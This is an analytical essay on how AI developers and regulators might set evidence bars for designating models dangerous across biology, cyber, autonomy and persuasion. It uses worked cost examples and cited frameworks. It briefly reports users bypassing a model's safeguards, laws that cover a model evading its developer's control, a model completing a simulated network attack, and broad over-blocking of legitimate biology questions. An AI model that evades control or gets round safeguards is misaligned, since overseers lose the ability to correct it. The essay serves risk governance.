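The conclusion also depends on cyber threats being less severe than biological ones, or on restrictions doing more harm in cyber. Anthropic seems to accept that cyber threats are less severe, since its August 2026 Risk Report lists biological and chemical weapons among its main threats but not cyber. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them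 in practice.

SecureBio describes biological risks as "offense-dominant", the claim in step 2, but offers no evidence for it. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists ways the same abilities could help defenders, from spotting outbreaks earlier to developing drugs and improving masks and ventilation. These are plans, and OpenAI reports no measured gain in protection. It also points out that progress in biology depends on laboratories, manufacturing and public-health agencies, which are unlikely to work as fast as software can be patched. OpenAI intends to give trusted institutions access to the stronger capabilities, so even if their defensive value turns out to be high, restricting the public version need not deprive the main defenders of them.

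Step 3 looks weaker. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, including requests to interpret a laboratory result or explain a symptom. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Holding the model back until it had better filters would have delayed everyone by weeks or months, including people with no interest in biology. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a narrower filter that cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic says this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

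Few people may need the most dangerous details, but many others ask similar questions. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. So the burden that safeguards place on legitimate research depends heavily on how well a filter can tell such work from weapons work, and the small number of people who need the riskiest knowledge is a poor guide to that burden. The argument still holds if B is large enough, but anyone who makes it should use the burden imposed by the filters that companies actually have.

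### If no model can be ruled out

A critic could accept all five steps and still think a low bar will soon become useless. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such long trials finish.

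If every future model falls into this zone, precautionary designation will cover all of them, and governments and customers won't be able to use it to identify which models should worry them most.

The designations could still be correct, since every new model should have the safeguards if its probability of danger really is above F/B. But when every new model is designated, the company can no longer use the designation to direct its strictest precautions to the worst cases, and outsiders can no longer treat it as a warning.

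One proposed remedy is to add warning levels between the main thresholds. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had passed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not its threshold for novel ones (CB-2), yet it added protections against both. Outsiders could not have predicted that decision from the thresholds alone.

The gap between the thresholds also makes it easier to conclude that a model is below the upper one. To show that a model has passed CB-2, testers need evidence about nearly the whole path from design to use, but they can show that it hasn't by pointing to a single step where the model fails or the evidence is missing. Promising results on the other steps will always look insufficient, even if everyone involved is honest.

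Each intermediate level would cover one bottleneck, and the company would commit in advance to a response if a model removes it. For example, the company could tighten access if people using the model finish a difficult laboratory step in half the time, or if experts rarely have to correct the model's advice on that step. Specialists would need to set the figures, and the levels could treat knowledge and practical execution separately. Outsiders could then see from a model's designation which bottleneck it had removed, and the company would have to justify any decision not to act.

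This would make designations more informative, but only by changing the capability threshold. The company would require good evidence of a smaller, measurable ability instead of accepting weak evidence of a large one. Someone who wants the same standard of proof in every domain could agree to that, so the remedy gives up part of the case for a lower bar. The remedy could also be slow. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's finding that this later model remained below CB-2, points out that the company depends on tests that need a lot of human work. Levels based on how quickly people complete laboratory steps would need such tests too.

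### Worst cases and past pandemics

Another objection is that a low bar depends on imagined disasters. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concedes that the possibility of AI helping people to make and use CBRN weapons is "not yet empirically established", and that nobody can use solid real-world statistics to calculate the expected damage. Anthropic also describes the danger as low-probability and high-impact, and says its own staff debate how large it is.

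Defenders of the lower bar reply that deadly pandemics have already happened. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, and COVID-19 killed millions. OpenAI's figure of millions of deaths is within that range.

That answers the objection about severity, but expected harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how often they succeed, and natural pandemics provide little evidence about either. Suppose that a pandemic costs $10 trillion and the safeguards cost $0.5 billion. The $50 billion of averted harm in the earlier example then implies that, if the model is dangerous, the safeguards have a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a pandemic. With the same pandemic cost but a 1 in 2,000 chance, B falls to $5 billion and the bar rises from 1% to 10%. With a 1 in 20,000 chance, the safeguards only just pay for themselves even if the model is certainly dangerous.

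COVID-19 does not seem to have made attempts at bioterrorism much more common. Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek assessed its effect in CTC Sentinel, West Point's terrorism journal, in 2022. They thought the pandemic might encourage apocalyptic cults and some extremists to seek biological weapons, but was more likely to discourage most other terrorist groups. They judged that it had improved some terrorists' abilities only modestly, and that its lessons might reduce the damage from a future attack. Their assessment predates the AI models at issue, which could change what a small group can do. But it suggests that the case for a very low bar needs evidence about attackers as well as pandemics.

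### Convincing others without proof

A company that acts without proof may also struggle to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could add safeguards and use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to require them too. It did add the safeguards, at what it considered a reasonable cost. But in explaining its revised policy in February 2026, Anthropic said that because it was unsure whether models had definitely passed the thresholds, it had "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

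The company's own decision also depends on what its rivals do. If a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, some attackers will use that one instead. If four in five would switch, the harm averted in the biology example falls from $50 billion to $10 billion, and the company's bar rises from 1% to 5%. One company's precaution averts more harm when other companies also take precautions, and weak evidence gives them less reason to do so.

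However, Anthropic attributed the weak case to uncertainty that would have existed whether or not the company took precautions. Waiting for better evidence would have left it with the same ambiguous tests and no extra safeguards. Anthropic also says that some other companies have introduced similar filters for biological weapons, so at least some precautions spread without proof. The company is not a neutral judge of its own influence, though.

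SecureBio would address the problem by giving outsiders better evidence. It wants independent testers to have proper access to new models, and standard tests for comparing models. It fears that without these, governments will improvise, as they did over Fable 5. The US Commerce Department, worried that users could bypass the model's safeguards, reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions.

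SecureBio already combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, on which newer models generally score higher. A commenter on the essay asked how anyone would prove that a higher-scoring model makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and not just better at answering test questions. Independent testers would make the scores easier to trust, but answering the commenter's question would still require the slow laboratory trials that have so far left Anthropic unsure.

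## The case for one evidential standard in every domain

The argument for a lower standard of evidence in biology depends on someone estimating how bad each kind of mistake would be, and at present that is usually the developer. People who want the same standard in every domain can accept that mistakes are worse in some domains than in others, but they object to letting a company with a product to sell decide how much worse.

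### What a self-interested developer would do

In the invented example, a developer counts the whole cost of the safeguards but expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm. In biology, it would designate a model as dangerous only if the chance of danger were above 10%, while the public would want it to do so above 1%. The gap is wider in cyber, where the safeguards cost $4 billion and would avert $10 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. The public would want the developer to designate the model above 40%, but the developer expects to pay for only $1 billion of the harm, so it never does, even when it is certain that the model is dangerous. If the chance of danger is 90%, the developer's refusal leaves society $5 billion worse off on average.

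Nobody knows exactly how much protection defenders lose when a company restricts a model, so the developer can pick a figure from the high end of the range and sincerely defend it. If every company had to designate at 20% in every domain, its estimate of that loss would no longer affect the decision.

A fixed bar still leaves the company to estimate the probability. Take the earlier test, which 98% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones pass. A developer that gave its model a 12% chance of being dangerous before the test ends up at 21% after a pass and has to designate, while one that started at 11% ends up at 19.5% and does not. Few people could explain why 12% is a better starting point than 11%, so a uniform bar restrains a company only if someone outside it also checks the probability.

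Making companies choose their bars in advance would also reduce their discretion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EU's Code of Practice does this. Companies decide how much risk to accept, but they must fix the criteria beforehand, so they can't relax them when a launch is near. That rule works just as well with a different bar in each domain.

### What outsiders can check

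Outsiders can hold a company to its standard only if the company has published it clearly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

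| What the reviewers scored | Median company | Best practice of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Setting a risk tolerance is in the second row, where even the combined best practice is poor. Every company scored below 25% for defining one. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision. Some commitments became weaker between versions without a clear justification.

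These scores are low, but the scale is demanding. The reviewers scored what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than their actual practice, and the scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. A simpler count by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is more favourable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that 9 of 12 company policies contain capability thresholds and 9 contain conditions for halting deployment.

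Two companies can set thresholds that can't be compared with each other. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm a model is likely to cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Companies also often rely on private tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

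So if a company had raised its standard of evidence for cyber to protect its sales, outsiders probably couldn't tell. That is a good reason to demand clear, published standards, although it isn't evidence that any company has done this. It is a weaker reason to demand the same standard in every domain, since an auditor could check four published standards almost as easily as one.

### Pressure from rivals

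Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a trigger that is weaker or harder to verify, others come under pressure to match it. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry.

The break-even rule can make this worse. In the earlier biology example, a rival's unprotected model raised the company's own bar from 1% to 5%, because most attackers would switch to the rival's model. If the rival reasons the same way, each company will use the other's lax bar to justify its own.

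A bar shared by all companies would stop this, even if it differed between domains. A regulator could require every company to use 1% in biology and 40% in cyber. The remaining argument for a single number is political. A regulator with four bars has to defend each of them against lobbying, and a company that wins a concession in cyber will ask for one in autonomy. Drug regulation has kept a near-universal 2.5% limit on the chance of approving a useless drug, despite calculations that some patients would be better off with a looser limit. That suggests a regulator can maintain a single number, even in cases where it should change it.

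### Costs that nobody can measure well

Testers can measure a model's pass rate to within a few percentage points by repeating a test, but estimates of harm are far less precise. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion for the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

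Suppose the $10 billion of averted harm in the cyber example corresponds to the central estimate of total damage and rises or falls in proportion to that damage. At the top of the range that the estimators consider reasonable, the safeguards avert $20 billion and the bar is a 20% probability. At the bottom, they avert $2 billion, which is less than they cost, so no probability is high enough. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any number.

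This is a serious problem for calculating exact bars, but rough estimates can still put two domains in the right order. If the invented figure for harm averted in biology were ten times too high, the bar there would be 10%, still below the lowest bar in the cyber range. The figure would have to be more than 20 times too high before that error alone could reverse the order. Someone might believe it is, given how little evidence there is about biological attacks, but they would have to argue for it.

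A uniform bar still depends on cost estimates. Under the break-even rule, a bar of 20% is right only if, when the model is dangerous, the safeguards avert harm worth five times their cost. Applying that bar everywhere assumes the same ratio in biology, cyber, autonomy and persuasion.

### What existing rules make uniform

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

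The trigger does not apply whatever the cause. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident has to involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

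The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same list, in amendments the governor signed in 2026 (New York Insurance Association, *Bills on the Move*, 2026).

A model only has to help a person to meet the definition in biology, but in cyber it has to act without meaningful supervision. A criminal who closely directed a model while it attacked a hospital would therefore seem to fall outside the definition. Persuasion is not on the list, though fraud by an unsupervised model could count as theft. The two laws thus apply one harm figure to quite different capabilities.

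The figure is a convention. An earlier version of the New York bill set it at 100 people, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Companies can also restate it loosely. The laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, but OpenAI's governance framework refers to more than 50 fatalities. OpenAI gives this only as an example of the risks it includes.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law specifies how sure a developer must be that a model has a dangerous capability. Large developers set and publish their own thresholds, then must comply with them. A company could require 1% confidence in biology and 40% in cyber without breaking either law. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's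 *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act, comes closer to treating the domains alike. The relevant part, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each one, a company must develop scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and define measurable tiers of capability. OpenAI's published framework has no such tiers for manipulation, which the company thinks it can handle better by monitoring after release.

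Yet the Code allows different standards of proof. Companies choose their own tiers and add a safety margin that must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Under the Code, scrutiny should also be proportionate to the risk, and precaution is appropriate where scientific data are incomplete. Lawmakers have so far agreed on a common process, and in the two American states on a common level of harm, but not on a common standard of proof.

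### The comparison with criminal law

Criminal courts in England and the United States use the same standard of proof for every charge. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whether the charge is shoplifting or murder. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, this implies that courts should convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%.

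One ratio between the harm of a wrongful acquittal and the harm of a wrongful conviction can serve for every crime if both harms rise together. A murderer who goes free is more dangerous than a shoplifter who goes free, but someone wrongly convicted of murder also loses far more. In designation, the two sides can move in opposite directions. From cyber to biology in the invented example, the harm averted rises fivefold while the cost of the safeguards falls to an eighth, so the bar drops from 40% to 1%.

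Courts also use different standards for different decisions. A civil claim usually needs only to be more likely true than not, and police can arrest someone on much weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict. Designation is more like an arrest than a conviction, because it comes early, can be undone and doesn't punish anyone. The standard for arrest doesn't depend on the crime, which a defender of the single bar could cite in reply, but the harm from a wrongful arrest varies much less between crimes than the burden of safeguards does between domains.

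The comparison with courts fails most clearly because a developer judges its own model, whereas a prosecutor has to persuade a judge or jury who gain nothing from a particular verdict. Adopting the courts' uniform standard without their independence would therefore achieve little.

### What a single bar would cost

The table applies a uniform 20% bar to the invented costs, in cases where that bar gives the wrong answer. The persuasion row uses the version with greater harm.

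| Domain | Chance of danger | Decision at a 20% bar | Cheaper decision | Expected loss from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10% | Do not designate | Designate | $4.5 billion |
| Autonomy | 10% | Do not designate | Designate | $2 billion |
| Cyber | 30% | Designate | Do not designate | $1 billion |
| Persuasion | 30% | Designate | Do not designate | $3 billion |

In biology, the company accepts $5 billion of expected harm to save $0.5 billion on safeguards. In cyber, it spends $4 billion to avert $3 billion of expected harm. The biology error costs almost $9.5 billion just below the bar, while the cyber error never costs more than $2 billion.

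A lower uniform bar would do better. At 7.5%, the largest possible loss in either biology or cyber is $3.25 billion. But identifying 7.5% as the best compromise requires the same cost estimates that made people want a uniform bar.

In cyber, the uniform 20% bar forces the self-interested developer to designate models that it would otherwise never designate. In biology, however, the developer would designate models at 10% without the rule. If it treated the uniform bar as permission to wait until 20%, the rule would make biology more dangerous than having no rule. A uniform bar is most useful where safeguards are expensive for the developer, and in this example they aren't expensive in biology.

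### A default with published exceptions

A better arrangement would set a default bar and let companies publicly choose a different one. If the default were 20%, a company that wanted 1% in biology or 40% in cyber would publish its reasons and its estimates of both costs before testing the model. If the estimates were sound, these bars would avoid the $4.5 billion loss in biology and the $1 billion loss in cyber. The default would apply where nobody could produce a credible estimate.

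Since developers usually gain from a higher bar, regulators could require outside approval to raise it above the common standard, but only a published explanation to lower it below that standard. Legitimate users would need some way to object, because much of the harm falls on them when a company lowers its bar too far.

Even if companies departed from the default in every domain, they would have to write down how much risk they accept and why, which none of the 12 companies in SaferAI's review did well. Publishing these departures could also put useful pressure on rivals, since Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment is evidence against claims that the same commitment is impractical for others.

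Some of the necessary legal rules already exist. A large developer in California that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and the EU Code requires companies to justify their criteria and keep a log of changes. Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. California lets companies redact trade secrets, and a forecast of lost sales, which is part of the cost of a false alarm, is an obvious thing to redact. The company must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an auditor with the power to demand it could still check whether the company made the forecast honestly.

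## The case for one limit on expected harm

A third view is that the standard of evidence should follow from how much harm people will tolerate. A regulator might set a limit of $1 billion of expected harm a year and apply it in every domain. A company would designate a model whenever releasing it without safeguards would add more expected harm than the limit. The rule would be the same in every domain, as supporters of a uniform bar want, but it would require less evidence where the possible harm is greater, as supporters of a lower bar in biology want.

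Let D be the harm that a dangerous model would add in a year, and T the limit. The company should designate when

pD > T, or equivalently p > T/D.

The table applies a $1 billion limit to the earlier invented figures. It assumes that safeguards would prevent all the added harm, so D equals B.

| Domain | D, added harm ($ billion) | Bar under the limit | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 50 | 2% | 1% |
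| Autonomy | 40 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Cyber | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 20% | None |
| Persuasion, with greater harm | 10 | 10% | 60% |

A single limit on expected harm still requires safeguards at a lower chance of danger in biology than in cyber. But it ignores what the safeguards cost, so it often leads to different decisions than a rule that weighs expected harm against that cost. With a limit of $1 billion, a 30% chance of danger in cyber would require the company to spend $4 billion on safeguards to avert $3 billion of expected harm. In biology, a 1.5% chance of danger means $0.75 billion of expected harm, which is within the limit, so the company can skip safeguards that would have cost only $0.5 billion. The two rules always lead to the same decision only if safeguards cost $1 billion in every domain.

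Under a limit on harm, as under a uniform bar, a developer gains nothing by exaggerating the cost of safeguards, but it can still understate the harm.

### Limits borrowed from other industries

Engineers have used such limits for decades. US aviation guidance, for example, allows at most a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed similar limits for AI. They point out that a regulator can measure cyber and CBRN risks in the same units, such as deaths or dollars, and set the same limit for both. If companies write a separate capability threshold for each domain, they may unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk.

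Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company releases a model. They would use the limit mainly to set capability thresholds. Analysts would work out how capable a model must be before its expected harm exceeds the limit, and testers would then check for that capability, which is easier to measure than risk. To allow for uncertainty, they would add a margin of safety, which they think should be larger when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. In practice, this margin would make the rule stricter in biology.

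They also accept that a regulator may set a looser limit where a technology has large benefits or safeguards are expensive. But if the regulator does this separately for each domain, there is no longer one limit. Many industries use two limits instead. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If a risk falls between the two limits, a company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A regulator could set the higher limit at the same level in every domain and consider costs only for risks below it.

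Other industries offer little guidance on where to put the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Some regulators also tolerate less expected harm from large accidents than from small ones. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people. A rule that held expected deaths constant would allow a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000, but the Dutch limit is 1 in a billion, 100 times stricter. A regulator with the same aversion to large disasters would set a lower bar in biology than the table does.

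### How to estimate the harm

A limit is useful only if someone can estimate the harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose attack scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each stage, and the damage from each success.
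3. Estimate these quantities with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose test results that indicate how much a model could change them.
5. Ask experts how much a given test result should change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers by drawing many random values from each expert's range, which gives a range for the total harm.

The fifth step depends most on judgement. For a companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) recruited nine security experts to make these estimates, but for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. To produce more estimates, they tried using language models in place of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

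### The calculation for cyber

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to turn this approach into thresholds that every company could share. For each kind of attack, the basic formula is

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success.

For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that would happen with it. They add up the differences and multiply the total by a figure for how widely the company releases the model.

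They divide the $500 billion estimate of yearly cybercrime damage (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) among ten kinds of attack. For example, they assume 80 million phishing attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of the added attempts would succeed, which adds $19.2 billion in damage.

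| Kind of attack | Harm without AI ($ billion) | Added with public access ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | 120 | 26.4 |
| Email fraud, and ransomware against small firms | 140 | 23.25 |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 150 | 18.0 |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations, software suppliers, infrastructure and national targets | 90 | 0.25 |
| Total | 500 | 67.9 |

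The total of $67.9 billion is far above the $1 billion limit. Even if defenders eliminated the added harm from the first two rows, which contain the most common attacks, $18.25 billion would remain.

Most of these inputs are the authors' own estimates, as they say repeatedly. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, so the large share from common attacks is an assumption, not a finding. The tiny share from the attacks most likely to kill people, such as those on infrastructure, is also an assumption.

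Anterola and colleagues also set the benefits to defenders at zero, so $67.9 billion is gross harm. Their $18.25 billion figure accounts for defenders cancelling some of the harm that AI adds, but not for any reduction in existing cybercrime. If defensive uses of AI cut existing damage by 14%, they would offset the whole $67.9 billion.

Other choices make the estimate too low. The calculation counts only additional attempts, so it assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If their phishing success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, the harm would increase by another $16 billion. The paper calls its gross figure an upper bound because it leaves out defenders, but the figure also leaves out existing criminals' gains, so it may not be one.

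The figure for attacks on large companies is especially uncertain. Anterola and colleagues assume a 60% success rate because Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. When they instead multiply the ransomware study's chances of success at each stage, they get 8.4%. They report this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

With the lower rate, the $18.25 billion figure falls to about $2.8 billion. If total cybercrime damage is also at the bottom of its range, the figure falls to about $0.55 billion, which is below the limit. Public access still exceeds the limit under any one of these changes, but not under all of them together.

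The $1 billion limit is also questionable. It comes from the California and New York laws, which apply it to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with a year's total harm, most of it from small crimes. They call it an order-of-magnitude reference. The limit is only 0.2% of the damage cybercrime already does each year, and they give no separate argument that this is the right amount to tolerate.

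### Harm depends on who gets the model

The release multiplier shows how the same model can be tolerable under one form of release and intolerable under another. Anterola and colleagues set it at 1 for public access through the company's servers and 2 for open weights, which anyone can copy and modify. For verified access, it ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers, who would seldom pass an identity check, to 0.09 for state attackers, who can pose as legitimate users.

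| Release | Added harm ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| Open weights | 135.8 |
| Public access | 67.9 |
| Public access with safety filters | 39.3 |
| Verified access | 0.32 |
| Internal use only | Less than 0.01 |

To stay under $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access allows. That figure would be about 7% if total cybercrime damage is at the bottom of its range, and about 0.7% if it is at the top.

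These multipliers are also guesses. To replace them, an auditor would need to know how many dishonest applicants pass the identity checks, how often users defeat the filters, how easily criminals can take over approved accounts, and how well the company protects the weights from theft. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat 1.5% as a target for audits and do not claim that any existing scheme meets it.

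Koessler and colleagues warn that counting harm from rivals' models as harm that would happen anyway could encourage every company to be reckless. Rivals cause the same problem for the break-even rule.

### A trigger that does not use the harm estimate

The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards once its model completed the simulated network attack even once within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026, and Anterola and colleagues regard the first successes as a real change in what models can do.

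Their harm estimate would be a poor trigger for safeguards. The estimate is still about $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the attack, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other common crimes. Applied literally, the $1 billion limit would require safeguards on models that failed every run, which the proposed trigger would exempt.

Anterola and colleagues try to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the outcome by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's true success rate to be above zero. But one success is always enough to meet this requirement. For example, one success in ten runs gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%.

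A rule that required the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate to exceed 5% would exclude OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and has an interval from about 3% to 56%. It would include Mythos Preview, whose interval starts at about 26%. A precautionary rule would instead use the upper end, which is 31% even for a model that fails all ten runs. The limit on harm does not determine which end to use, so the company still has to choose a standard of evidence.

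The proposed shared trigger would still be an improvement, because it would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI designated GPT-5.5 as High in cyber and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required nothing for Mythos Preview, which did better than GPT-5.5 on the same test.

### Why biology gets no number

In biology, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. When an attacker has several routes through a stage, such as ordering DNA or taking a sample from a patient, the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance for any single route.

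They stop there because they have no reliable figures to use. Cybercrime leaves records, so analysts can correct a bad estimate of attempts, success rates or damage. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three are hypothetical. Experts can estimate how likely an imagined attacker is to complete each stage, but nobody can check those estimates against real attacks.

Existing tests do not fill the gap. Models have reached the top scores on some tests of planning knowledge, but there are few good tests of the later stages, which depend more on materials and manual skill. Anthropic's laboratory trials come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Anterola and colleagues can only describe the evidence that a future threshold would need. The threshold might apply when a model at least doubles the chance of a successful attack in the 90th percentile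 of simulated outcomes and the gains come from the stages that now stop most attackers.

The method therefore gives no figure in the domain where missing a dangerous capability could do the most harm. A regulator could still work backwards from the limit. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, a limit on expected harm of $1 billion a year allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of one each year. Experts who cannot estimate the added chance may still be able to say whether they are confident it is below 1 in 10,000. If they aren't, a precautionary rule would require designating the model.

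A yearly limit could also miss slow threats. Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a limit on harm within 12 months of release would not count the harm from a weapon that took that long.

### Speed instead of harm for automated research

Anterola and colleagues drop expected harm for automated AI research. Faster research could worsen every other risk by giving defenders less time to respond and making new models harder to understand, but it does not lead to one kind of attack whose frequency and damage someone could estimate.

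They use the speed of progress instead. A model would cross the threshold if AI progress ran at five times its earlier trend for at least three months. This comes from OpenAI's threshold. They show that it is roughly equivalent to Anthropic's, which requires twice the normal speed for a year, since both produce 12 months of extra progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many tests into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 points a year earlier. That is 2.7 times as fast, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

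The measure is backward-looking, since a new model cannot have caused the progress that produced it. It also reflects what companies have already accepted, because the paper looked for the least demanding threshold that would fit the policies of all three leading developers. It may be a sensible warning sign, but nobody has shown that five times the trend corresponds to $1 billion of expected harm or any other amount. The paper does not cover persuasion, so the single limit on harm has so far produced figures only for cyber.

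### A second attempt from Berkeley

Six months earlier, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had proposed a different way to estimate cyber risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Analysts can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion in one network and update the estimate as new evidence arrives. The report applies the method to phishing, where AI can make messages more convincing, tailor them to each victim and send more of them, but can also help block them.

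A network's main advantage is that it can represent causes that vary together. Suppose an attack needs two steps, and experts give a model a 50% chance of being good enough for each. The chance that it can do both is 25% if the two abilities are unrelated, but 50% if a model that is good at one is always good at the other. Skills such as writing malware and avoiding detection probably go together, in which case multiplying the probabilities would understate the danger.

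However, networks quickly become hard to fill in as causes are added. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods and attackers responding. The Berkeley researchers think thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one, but do not propose a figure.

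### False precision and hidden judgement

The main objection to both methods is that they turn guesses into numbers that look like measurements. Koessler and colleagues worry that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each stage of an attack. That would make it harder for one person to control the result, but small biases would still multiply. If five assessors each reduce their estimate by a fifth, the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds falls by about two-thirds.

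People who developed the two methods share some of these doubts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, reported that adding detail to a model can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Nobody can properly validate a model of catastrophes that have not happened, and waiting for them to happen would defeat the purpose of the model. Workshop participants also raised a problem with using language models as experts, since analysts would be relying on the same kind of system whose danger they were trying to estimate.

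Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. Outsiders cannot check a judgement that a company never writes down. The cyber calculation supports this reply. Because Anterola and colleagues published their inputs, not just their conclusion, a reader can see that they used 60% where another method gave 8.4%, and can work out how much the difference affects the result.

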